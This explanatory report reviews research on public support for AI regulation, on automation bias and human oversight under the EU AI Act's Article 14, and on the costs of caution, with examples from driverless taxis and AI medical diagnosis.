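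The frightening and hopeful articles raised support for regulation about equally, and the condition for a worthwhile rule, $e \times p \times L > r$, suggests why. Readers of the frightening article had a higher $p$, the probability of the loss. Readers of the hopeful one were more inclined to think that regulation would work, which is a higher $e$. Either change makes a rule look more worthwhile. But support for a six-month pause in development rose most among readers of the frightening article. A pause appeals mainly to people who think the danger is urgent, and a reader who has just learned of promising safety work has less reason to want one.

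Each tone had only one article, so some other feature of the texts could explain the differences. Johanna also warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. Support for an agency increased with all three articles, so that finding is more believable than any ranking of the tones.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages about AI, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and picked the most and least compelling, with actions such as signing a petition or contacting a representative in mind. Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle, and those about extinction scored lowest.

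This result and Johanna's could both be right, although they seem to conflict, because the two studies made different comparisons. Johanna compared an article on catastrophe with no article, whereas Trippenbach and colleagues compared messages with one another and had no control group. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 people in 100 would sign a petition without any message, 9 after reading about extinction and 12 after reading about jobs. The extinction message would rank last, but it would still nearly double the number of signatures.

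The ranking also measures what people find compelling, which may differ from what they do. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs, the top-ranked theme, but rarely connected the threat to their own job with politics. Many thought it was up to them to retrain. And with only three messages per theme, one badly worded message can greatly lower a theme's score. Mental health did poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme's average score would have been zero, meaning that people chose its other messages as best and worst about equally often.

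Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public to demand rules on AI, and they recommend talking about jobs and children to do this. Their data support this recommendation better than their stronger claim that most people may be unable to engage with warnings of extinction. People aged 18 to 24 ranked extinction fourth of the six themes, and Johanna's participants clearly engaged with it.

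### Does the word "AI" matter?

These experiments varied how dangerous or useful AI seemed, but none isolated how capable it seemed. Experiments on wording come a little closer to doing so, because "computer program" suggests something less capable than "artificial intelligence" even when both refer to the same software.

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer and colleagues tested whether the names that journalists, policymakers and researchers use for systems that make or support decisions affect how laypeople judge those systems. In the second of two studies, participants rated systems called "artificial intelligence" as less fair and less trustworthy than those given some other names, according to Tech Monitor, a technology news site. But the task the system performed affected their judgments more than its name did. Someone who dislikes software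 choosing whom to hire will probably still dislike it if the employer calls it a program.

The second of two more recent experiments also measured behaviour. Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, gave 568 people advice under different labels, on either stock prices or romantic attraction. They measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

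$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final estimate} - \text{first estimate}}{\text{advice} - \text{first estimate}}.$$

A person who first guesses that a stock will reach $100, receives advice of $140 and settles on $120 has given the advice a weight of 0.5, because they moved halfway toward it. People followed advice from an "algorithm" more than advice from a "chatbot", regardless of the kind of task.

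Chacon and colleagues compared different words and measured both which label people preferred and whether they followed the advice, so their study was not a repeat of the earlier one. Both studies found that a label can affect trust even when the system stays the same. They also suggest that a grander or more fashionable name doesn't always increase trust. A company that calls its product "AI" to make it sound powerful may gain less trust than it hoped.

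Describing software in human terms seems to have less effect than critics of hype fear. Many of those critics object to verbs such as "understands" and "decides", which they say make a system seem more powerful than it is and hide its faults. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) reports an experiment on whether such language makes people trust a product more. Certain combinations of product and wording appeared to influence trust more than the human-like wording alone.

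Definitions can change what people think AI is. In a pilot survey for the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people answered nine questions about AI, read one of five definitions, and answered the same questions again. All five definitions described AI as a way of finding patterns in large amounts of data. Scores improved, and 21% of participants said their understanding had changed. The two most effective definitions also made people less likely to describe AI as conscious. But everyone read a definition, so some of the improvement may have come from answering the questions twice.

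A definition like this also frames AI. It corrects the belief that chatbots are conscious, but it can lead readers to underestimate what AI can do. A reader who pictures a tool for sorting data would hardly expect it to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who wants to give the public a neutral starting point has to decide which of these two errors is worse.

A less trusted name for AI might increase support for regulation, because people who distrust AI tend to favour restricting it, but none of these studies on wording asked participants whether they wanted a law. The US order renaming AI could change public support for rules if the name affects trust and trust affects views on policy, but the first link is weak.

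### What people want before anyone frames the question

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. In all seven countries, people on average agreed that AI requires regulation. Agreement was strongest in China, Britain and the United States, and weakest, though still substantial, in South Africa and India.

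Lundgren and Tallberg then ran a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between pairs of invented proposals. The proposals' features vary independently and at random, so researchers can measure how much each one affects people's choices. In this experiment, the proposals put either safety or innovation first, relied on either governments or companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. People chose proposals that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first. The gaps in favour of governments and international rules were about a quarter as large. When people rated the proposals one by one, even those with a less popular feature averaged above the midpoint of the scale.

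Before each set of choices, participants read a balanced account of AI's benefits and risks in the workplace, policing or war. The preference for safety held in all three. Voters usually hear more than one side, so these answers are probably a better guide to settled opinion than those given right after reading a one-sided article. Some countries were exceptions. The preference for safety was not statistically significant in China, Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Brazilians slightly preferred to let technology companies regulate themselves.

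People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to want it regulated, and so were people who knew more about it. Neither political ideology nor trust in government made a significant difference. Similarly, *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists* (2025) found that Americans' ideology predicted their views of climate science much better than their views of AI.

Support for regulation also varies with people's political views and whom they trust. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) found in a 2023 survey that Americans who trusted the government were more likely to support slowing AI development or banning some kinds of AI, while those who trusted AI companies or the technology itself were less likely to. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed a 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people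 in Germany and found that support for legal requirements depended on political leaning and on whether people thought the EU's planned rules were adequate.

The results may differ because the surveys asked different questions. Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI needs regulation in general, and a person can agree with that while distrusting the politicians in office, but a ban needs a government to enforce it. US state legislators likewise agreed across parties on regulation in general but not on specific rules. The surveys also differ in date and country, which could matter as much.

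People who see AI as risky are more likely to want it regulated, but this doesn't show that frightening people would produce the same support. Some people may worry about AI and favour regulation because they are cautious in general. The experiments are a better test of a message's effect, and in them, large changes in belief led to small changes in support for regulation.

Elected politicians may also hold different opinions from their voters. Many legislators come from the group of people with high incomes, advanced education and managerial or professional jobs. In the seven-country survey, that group favoured putting safety before innovation, but less strongly than other people did.

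### Why frames have so little room

When most people already support regulation, a frame can win over only the rest. If a share $s$ of the public supports a rule and a message persuades a fraction $c$ of everyone else, support rises by

$$c(1 - s).$$

If a message persuades one in ten of the people who oppose a rule or are undecided, support rises by 6 percentage points when 40% of the public already supported the rule, but by only 2.5 points when 75% did. An experiment would need about 4,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the smaller rise, compared with about 1,060 for the larger one. Even a persuasive message should therefore produce small or uncertain results when support is already high.

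High existing support cannot be the whole explanation, though. In the experiment by Brodeur and colleagues, the control group's average support for regulation was about 42 out of 100, so it had plenty of room to rise, yet the negative message added only five points. High support also doesn't explain why good news about AI fails to reduce it, since high support has plenty of room to fall. A better explanation for both results is that many people generally believe new and powerful technologies need rules, and one article about AI's benefits or drawbacks gives them little reason to change their minds.

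The experiments also measure opinion within minutes of reading. Johanna asked people whether they meant to discuss AI's risks in the next six months but did not check later whether they had, and Hoes and Gilardi used new participants for each experiment. The effects may fade within days, especially once people read an article that takes the other side. They could also build up if people see the same frame every week for years, which no single-session experiment can show.

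Real events may change support for regulation more than any article does. For example, support among local officials in the United States rose sharply over the year in which ChatGPT appeared. Those officials are not the general public, and other events that year may also have contributed, but they had seen what a new system could do, not just read about it.

Framing might do more to change how much people care about regulation than whether they support it. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where two of the *From Catastrophic to Concrete* authors work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries. Respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health or unemployment. Voters can agree that AI needs regulation without ever voting on that basis, so a legislator who ignores the majority may not lose votes for it. Trippenbach and colleagues report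 that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley Park summit, then rose in late August 2025 with news stories about AI and suicide, including the death of the teenager Adam Raine. Most people who searched probably already favoured regulation, and the news gave them a reason to look it up.

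## Do people who trust AI check it less, and can the law correct this?

People who think well of AI seem to check it less. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions marked as coming from AI, some of which were wrong. Participants with a more favourable view of AI were less likely to correct the wrong ones. The European Union's AI Act tries to correct this by making reviewers aware of the problem. In several experiments, though, people followed bad advice even after receiving a warning or an explanation.

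### Why people stop checking

Suppose the caseworker in the benefits office has 60 files to finish today. Reading the medical evidence takes 15 minutes per file, or 15 hours in all, while accepting the model's recommendation takes one click. Some files will go unread whatever the caseworker thinks of AI. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) lists workload among the causes of automation bias that psychologists have proposed, along with tiredness, complicated tasks and the design of the screen.

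It is less clear that hurrying people makes them rely on a system more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI in pathology, cites one study that found this and another that found the opposite. The effort of checking may matter more than time pressure. In the labelling experiment, people also left more errors uncorrected when a correction took extra work, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, reports that people defer more to output that is harder to verify.

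It is even harder to read a model's output carefully when the model has a good record. A caseworker who has agreed with the model on the last 40 files has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. In 2018 a self-driving car in the United States killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, after just under 20 minutes in autonomous mode. The car alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before the collision, according to The Parliament Magazine.

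*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Part of each gap exists because correct suggestions helped the radiologists. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those ten contributed to the gaps.

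Advice may also carry extra weight because it comes from a machine. In an experiment summarised in Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop*, Sele and Chugunova asked 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, to predict other people's scores in a maths test from short profiles. The students could choose estimates from a statistical model or from people. The researchers picked human estimates that almost exactly matched the model's and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average. When students had to accept an estimate unchanged, they chose the model's 66% of the time. Letting them adjust the estimate raised this share by seven percentage points, but they adjusted the model's estimates less often than the human ones.

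The students were also less likely to adjust estimates with large errors than those with small errors, and they tended to make smaller changes to the estimates with large errors. This is worrying because reviewers most need to catch large errors. But the students had little information to check the estimates against, only a short profile, and a caseworker with a full medical file has a better chance of catching such errors.

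Blame can also discourage people from overriding an AI, because a caseworker who follows a wrong recommendation can point to the system, while one who wrongly overrides it made the mistake alone. An agency that punishes staff only for approving bad outputs would create the opposite incentive. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues interviewed 13 recruiters and bankers who had taken part in an experiment with AI recommendations. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their employer, showed no wish to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI.

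### What happens when the advice is wrong

In *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues tested 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles. These caseworkers help people apply for benefits but do not decide the applications. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about food stamps between May and July 2025. A control group of 31 worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside every question. The researchers prepared the suggestions in advance and varied the share that was correct, so the results do not depend on how good chatbots were in 2025.

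| Accuracy of the chatbot | Average accuracy of the caseworkers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 49% |
| 53–73% | 57% |
| 80–93% | 73% |
| 96–100% | 76% |

Even a poor chatbot helped on average. But on the easiest questions, which caseworkers usually got right on their own, a wrong suggestion cut their accuracy by two thirds. The caseworkers also ignored a lot of good advice. On hard questions, caseworkers whose chatbot was always right scored only 65%, though the control group scored just 22%.

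Telling these caseworkers to trust the chatbot less would have led them to accept fewer wrong suggestions but reject more correct ones. They lacked a way to tell good suggestions from bad ones. The researchers had asked them not to use Google or other chatbots, so the experiment measured whether people recognise a wrong answer, not how often they would look it up.

*AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several trials with doctors that show a similar difficulty. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model did well by itself. In a 2026 trial, doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but the trial did not show that doctor and AI together beat the AI alone. In another experiment, systematically biased advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual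 explanations of the advice did not remove the effect.

Gaudeul and colleagues, who mostly work for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, ran a larger experiment with 1,411 recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023. Each chose twelve times between two job applicants or two borrowers. The candidates were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals' pay depended on how a person they chose had performed. About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The rest saw grades from a "fair" AI that used neither.

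The professionals followed both systems at the same low rate. Even when the AI's output clearly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, although most of them would have earned more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

Yet the generic AI changed who got the jobs and loans. Professionals who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair AI showed no such tendency, and those who used the generic AI discriminated against women. Reviewers can evidently reject many of a system's recommendations and still be influenced by its bias.

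The researchers had warned all reviewers using the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, but the system influenced them anyway. This evidence against warnings is not conclusive, because the warning may have helped a little and no group used the generic AI without one for comparison. The pay also rewarded picking strong performers, so some reviewers may have decided that discriminating was profitable.

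### Where automation bias did not appear

In two experiments on public-sector decisions, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than a human expert's, though people can still defer too much to advice of any kind. In the second experiment, participants tended to follow predictions of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from a machine or a person. Gaudeul and colleagues cite other work on this selective reliance, in which people use an AI's advice when it supports what they already believe.

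People seem to check AI more carefully when they have expertise and a personal stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own field. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, where workers earn more by finishing quickly, and gave them tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. Some of the bias in such studies may come from participants who had no reason to check. That can't be the whole explanation, since the radiologists were experts doing a task from their own work.

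Reliance in real offices is more varied than in most experiments.

- Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that they disregarded scores in the middle of the range but paid attention to extreme ones.
- Judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and later drifted back, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).
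- Arni and Körtner (2026), in *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment*, gave caseworkers in public employment agencies predictions of how long each job seeker would be out of work. The predictions were supposed to direct more effort to people at risk of long unemployment. The caseworkers did change their behaviour, but not in the way intended.

Doctors in a trial of a chatbot that prepares patients' cases for specialists did not seem to copy from it wholesale. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports that a statistical test could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from the notes of those who did not. But the result would have been the same if the doctors had ignored the chatbot.

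### Does it matter what people hear about the system?

None of these experiments compared people told that a system was brilliant with people told that the same system was unreliable. That comparison would show whether AI hype weakens checks. In the labelling experiment, people already had their own attitudes to AI, so some other trait could explain why those who liked AI made fewer corrections. The radiologists got a good first impression of the system from its ten correct suggestions, but there was no second group of radiologists who got a bad one.

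The evidence from recruiters and bankers comes closest, because they heard different descriptions of the AI and followed it equally often. But the descriptions concerned fairness rather than ability, and the two systems themselves differed. Chacon and colleagues found that a change of name alone can affect reliance. A manager's enthusiasm for a new system could plausibly make caseworkers read fewer files, but the evidence is indirect.

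### When a reviewer makes decisions worse

More checking is not always better, because reviewers also overturn correct outputs. In a hypothetical example, an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A wary reviewer catches 30 of the errors but also overturns 57 of the 950 correct outputs. A trusting reviewer catches 10 errors and overturns 10 correct outputs. In the table's last column, a missed error counts as ten times as harmful as an overturned correct output.

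| Reviewer | Errors missed | Correct outputs overturned | Wrong decisions | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50 | 0 | 50 | 500 |
| Trusting | 40 | 10 | 50 | 410 |
| Wary | 20 | 57 | 77 | 257 |

If every wrong decision counts the same, the wary reviewer is worse than no reviewer, and the trusting one makes no difference. With the ten-to-one weighting, the wary reviewer is easily the best choice. That weighting might suit an office where a missed error takes away a disabled person's income, while a wrongful reversal continues a payment for a few months too long.

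In general, let $h$ be the number of errors a reviewer catches, $f$ the number of correct outputs they overturn, and $k$ the harm of a missed error relative to a wrongful reversal. Review reduces total harm if

$$k \times h > f.$$

The wary reviewer meets this condition when $k$ is above $57/30 = 1.9$. The wary reviewer catches 20 more errors than the trusting one but also overturns 47 more correct outputs, so wariness is the better policy when $k$ is above $47/20 = 2.35$.

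The right amount of checking also depends on how good the system is. Suppose a new version makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases, and both reviewers catch the same share of errors and overturn the same share of correct outputs as before. The total harm is 100 with no reviewer, about 90 with the trusting reviewer and about 99 with the wary one. An agency that correctly believes its AI has improved this much has good reason to check it less.

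But an agency that wrongly believes this because it trusted the vendor will choose the trusting reviewer and suffer a harm of 410 instead of 257. The opposite mistake, keeping the wary reviewer after the AI has improved, adds only about 9 units of harm. With other numbers, the second mistake could be the worse one, and the example leaves out the reviewers' salaries. It also assumes that reviewers stay just as alert when errors become five times rarer, which seems optimistic.

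### What Article 14 requires

The AI Act relies on human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. The Commission estimated that these make up 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market. Under Article 14, providers (the companies that develop these systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Providers must also enable those people to "remain aware" of automation bias, a term the Act itself uses. Under Article 26(2), deployers (the organisations that use the systems) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties do not apply yet because the EU has postponed them.

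The legal scholars Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 of the AI Act is the first provision in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They welcome the attention to psychology but doubt that the provision will do much as it stands, because a provider might think that a paragraph about automation bias in the manual is enough to comply. They argue that courts should demand more, since Article 14 requires effective oversight and a warning that changes nothing does not meet that requirement.

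The experiment with recruiters and bankers supports them, since a warning did not stop the generic AI from influencing people. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of that experiment, recommends measures that go beyond awareness: clear guidelines on when to override an AI, data for reviewers on their own performance, and continuous monitoring of outcomes.

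Laux and Ruschemeier also object that Article 14 places the duty on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the two involved. A provider controls the screen and the instructions, but only the agency can cut the number of files a caseworker must finish in a day from 60 to 30. The Act mentions automation bias only among the provider's duties, though Laux and Ruschemeier think courts could read a similar duty into Article 26. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, also criticise the Act for not specifying how organisations should arrange oversight or how long it should last.

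#### How would anyone prove a breach?

Awareness is hard to prove because it is a state of mind. One bad decision doesn't show that a reviewer was biased, since careful caseworkers sometimes approve wrong recommendations too. Researchers detect automation bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and recreating those conditions for a court case would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine how the agency organised the work and the times recorded for each decision. An expert could infer over-reliance without an experiment if, for example, a caseworker approved 40-page files eight seconds after opening them.

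A court may also have to know what the right decision was, which people can reasonably dispute. Laux and Ruschemeier borrow an example from hiring. A provider states that its system is fair if it selects women at a rate at least 80% of the rate for men. From ten women and ten men, the system picks three women and four men. This ratio of 75% fails the test, but one more woman would have made it 100%, so an employer could reasonably regard the result as fair. If the reviewer accepts the list, nobody can easily tell whether this was automation bias or sound judgment.

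Article 14 does not cover every system used in a sensitive field. Under Article 6(3), a provider may decide for itself that such a system is not high-risk, for example because it is not meant to replace or influence a person's earlier assessment without proper human review. Automation bias is a reason to doubt that the review will be proper, but Article 14 does not require the provider of a system exempted on this ground to guard against it.

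The duty could also make reviewers too suspicious. Article 14 covers excessive acceptance of AI output but not excessive rejection, so a provider worried about fines has a reason to encourage overrides. When reviewers reversed correct decisions, the mistakes would harm the deployer and the people those decisions were about.

The EU's older data protection regulation may protect people better in some cases. It gives them a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice considered the whole process of granting a loan and held that an automated credit score can count as the decision if the lender's final choice depends decisively on it, even when a person has the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a company could satisfy Article 14 and still break the data protection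 rules. The court's approach has the advantage of taking into account what the reviewer actually contributed, although outsiders will often find that hard to prove.

### Can an oversight rule protect a flawed system?

Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring human oversight can legitimise flawed systems. An agency that wants to buy a doubtful system can answer its critics by promising that a person will review every decision. If that person cannot catch the errors, the promise makes the purchase look acceptable without making anyone safer. When a claimant wrongly loses an income, the blame falls on the caseworker who clicked "approve", while the vendor and the managers can say they followed the rules.

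The trusting reviewer in the example fits this description fairly well. The office gets 50 decisions wrong with or without that reviewer, but it can advertise human oversight only if it has one. Article 6(3) raises a similar worry, because a promise of human review can help a system avoid the stricter rules.

The strength of this argument depends on what the agency would have done without an oversight rule. If critics would have stopped the purchase, the rule has done harm. If the agency would have bought the system anyway, even a weak reviewer may be better than none. The totals of 410 and 500 suggest this is the case when missed errors are serious.

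#### Reasons to keep a person

The best evidence for human checks on AI comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial (N = 4,681) in a US county where teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For some families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the predicted risk that a child would enter foster care. Hospital admissions for injuries were 29% lower among children whose teams could see the score, though these teams investigated no more families overall.

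The social workers used their own judgement alongside the score. Records of their discussions show that, with the score summarising the family's history, they paid more attention to information it left out, such as the new allegation and which adult had custody. They also identified children who came to little harm among those the algorithm rated as high-risk. No group in the trial left the decision to the algorithm, so Grimon and Mills estimated the best result it could have achieved alone. The teams with the score compared well with that estimate, but the comparison is imprecise.

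These social workers had advantages over the students and caseworkers in the other experiments. They had information that the algorithm lacked, they discussed each family in a team of about six, and they had helped to design the tool and knew what it covered. A caseworker who works alone with only the information the model uses has much less to add.

A person can also catch an error that no statistic would have predicted. In *Fault Lines* (2026), an interview study of AI in the British public sector, one participant described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary was completely different from the original. She noticed because she read it, and the participant thought the client might otherwise have received the wrong care plan.

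Corrêa and colleagues give two further reasons for human oversight that do not depend on accuracy. A person can answer for a decision, and the law can make them or their employer compensate the victim, whereas an AI system has no legal liability. A person can also respond to circumstances the rules don't cover, as when a teacher learns that a failing student is looking after siblings at home. Both reasons require a reviewer with enough time and authority to change the outcome. A caseworker with 60 files a day can be blamed for a decision but has too little time to take real responsibility for it.

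#### Testing the reviewer as well as the system

An article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, argued that lawmakers should stop assuming that oversight works. It proposed that the assessment of every high-risk system include a randomised trial of whether people can use the system's good advice and reject the bad. It also said that nobody should use a system in its current form if it had biases that reviewers could not prevent. Its author had found in an experiment that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice.

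Laux and Ruschemeier agree that testing could be the "gold standard", but they expect little support for requiring such expensive tests for every high-risk system. They suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should at least refer to current research on automation bias, perhaps with a checklist of causes and remedies.

A simpler test might cost less than feared. An agency could slip 50 files with known errors into a caseworker's ordinary work over several months. A caseworker who catches 20% of errors would find about 10, and rarely more than 16. One who catches 60% would find about 30, and rarely fewer than 23, so the agency could tell the two apart quite reliably. Without planted errors, the agency would need about 1,000 files to get 50 errors from a system that is wrong 5% of the time, and someone would have to establish the right answer in every file. The agency would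 also need to plant correct files, so that it could count wrongful reversals, and remove all the planted files before they affected a claimant.

The provider could not do this alone before selling the system, because the result depends on the agency's workload and staff, and on which outputs the agency sends for review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of how public services should test AI, makes this last point and calls for tests of reviewers' actual decisions. Suppose the agency in the earlier example could identify 200 cases that contained 40 of the 50 errors. The wary reviewer would then catch 24 errors and overturn about 10 correct outputs, for a total harm of about 270, which is almost as good as 257 and takes a fifth of the work. But the agency would have to choose those cases based on the model's known errors, not on how difficult they look to a person.

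A test result also goes out of date. *Beyond accuracy* repeated some runs about five months later under a model name that did not fix the version, so it could not separate the effect of different settings from changes over time. If an agency tests its caseworkers on one version of a model and then accepts an automatic update, it no longer knows how many of the model's errors the caseworkers catch.

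## When does caution about AI do harm?

Caution about AI does harm when it keeps people from using a system that would have served them better than what they have now. Anyone who accuses lawmakers of over-caution therefore has three things to show:

- The system does better than the realistic alternative, which might be a tired driver, a doctor with no specialist to ask, or no service at all.
- The restriction actually stops people from using it.
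- A lighter rule, or no rule, would have left people better off, counting the harm that the restriction prevents.

A restriction that blocks a good system can still be justified under the threshold formula, for example if it also blocks a much worse one.

### Driverless cars

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, runs taxis with nobody at the wheel in several American cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives the latest independent comparison with human drivers. (IIHS is the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that insurers fund.)

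For most of the period, companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these in about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. That is 68% below the rate for human drivers in the same places, which works out at about 4 per million. Because 64 crashes is a small sample, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 75%. Crashes with injuries were 81% less frequent. The overall reduction was much smaller in San Francisco (35%) than in Phoenix (76%), and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

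Waymo's own, more recent figures cover 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries. That is about 840 fewer injury crashes, including about 55 serious ones. The injury figure is reassuringly close to the IIHS one, though both analyses rely on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. Neither covers enough miles to compare deaths. Americans have a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three over the distance Waymo covered.

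In September 2026, some members of the Minneapolis City Council wanted to require a human monitor in the driver's seat of every driverless taxi, citing safety and the jobs of Uber and Lyft drivers (MPR News, *As Waymo test-driving continues, Minneapolis considers autonomous vehicle restrictions*, 2026). The council passed an ordinance, but Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it (CBS News, *Minneapolis Mayor Jacob Frey vetoes driverless rideshare ordinance*, 2026). The ordinance would have required a person in each vehicle, and on 15 October the council failed to override the veto (FOX 9, *Driverless rideshares*, 2026). Supporters plan to try again (MPR News, *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules*, 2026).

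The ordinance never took effect, but a rough calculation shows the harm it might have done. Suppose driverless taxis replaced 10 million miles of human driving in Minneapolis each year. Waymo's cars average 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, so keeping them out would mean about 31 more injury crashes a year. The estimate would be about 14 at the rates for Phoenix, where human drivers crash less.

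Both estimates could be wrong for Minneapolis. Waymo's figures come from Phoenix, Los Angeles, San Francisco, Austin and Atlanta, none of which has winters like Minnesota's. The taxis would also mostly replace Uber and Lyft drivers, who may drive more safely than the average motorist, and some passengers would otherwise have taken a bus. A company could also have complied by hiring a monitor for every car, though that expense would remove much of the reason to build driverless cars.

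A monitor might not add much safety either. IIHS warns that supervising a partly automated car is monotonous and leads to lapses of attention. Lighter rules could address some of the council's worries more directly. For example, driverless taxis have got in the way of emergency crews, a harm that crash rates don't measure. San Diego's council asked for more safeguards after months of news about such incidents (Trevellyan, 2026, *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis*). Minneapolis could admit a small number of cars for one winter and require companies to give firefighters a way to move a stopped car.

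Lawmakers could also require driverless-car companies to disclose how many miles their cars drive. US regulators make companies report crashes but not miles, and only Waymo publishes its miles, so nobody can work out how often its competitors' cars crash per mile. The safety evidence therefore supports allowing Waymo's cars rather than driverless cars in general.

A council that restricts driverless taxis to protect drivers' jobs, rather than for safety, may be judging AI's abilities quite accurately. Evidence about crash rates would not show that its decision was wrong, because the decision doesn't depend on how safely the taxis drive.

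### Medical diagnosis

AI's advantage over doctors looks even larger than its advantage over drivers, but the evidence so far comes from simulations. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a test of MAI-DxO, a system in which a language model plays a panel of doctors who debate what to ask and which tests to order. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Doctors scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

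*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the simulation. The doctor or the AI starts with two or three sentences about a patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to one diagnosis. A separate AI model holds the full case file and reveals only what they ask for. If they order a test that the patient never had, the model invents a plausible result, because answering "not available" would hint that the test was irrelevant. Physicians reviewed 508 of these answers and flagged eight as possibly inappropriate.

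This is much closer to real medicine than a multiple-choice exam, but it has gaps that matter for decisions about patients. The most serious is that the hard cases include nobody who is well or has a harmless complaint, so Nori and colleagues could not measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 patients in 1,000 have a serious illness. An AI that finds nine of them but also suspects the illness in 50 healthy people is not clearly better than a doctor who finds seven and suspects it in ten healthy people. The emergency cases are more ordinary, but they come from a database of emergency room admissions, which probably also contains few healthy people.

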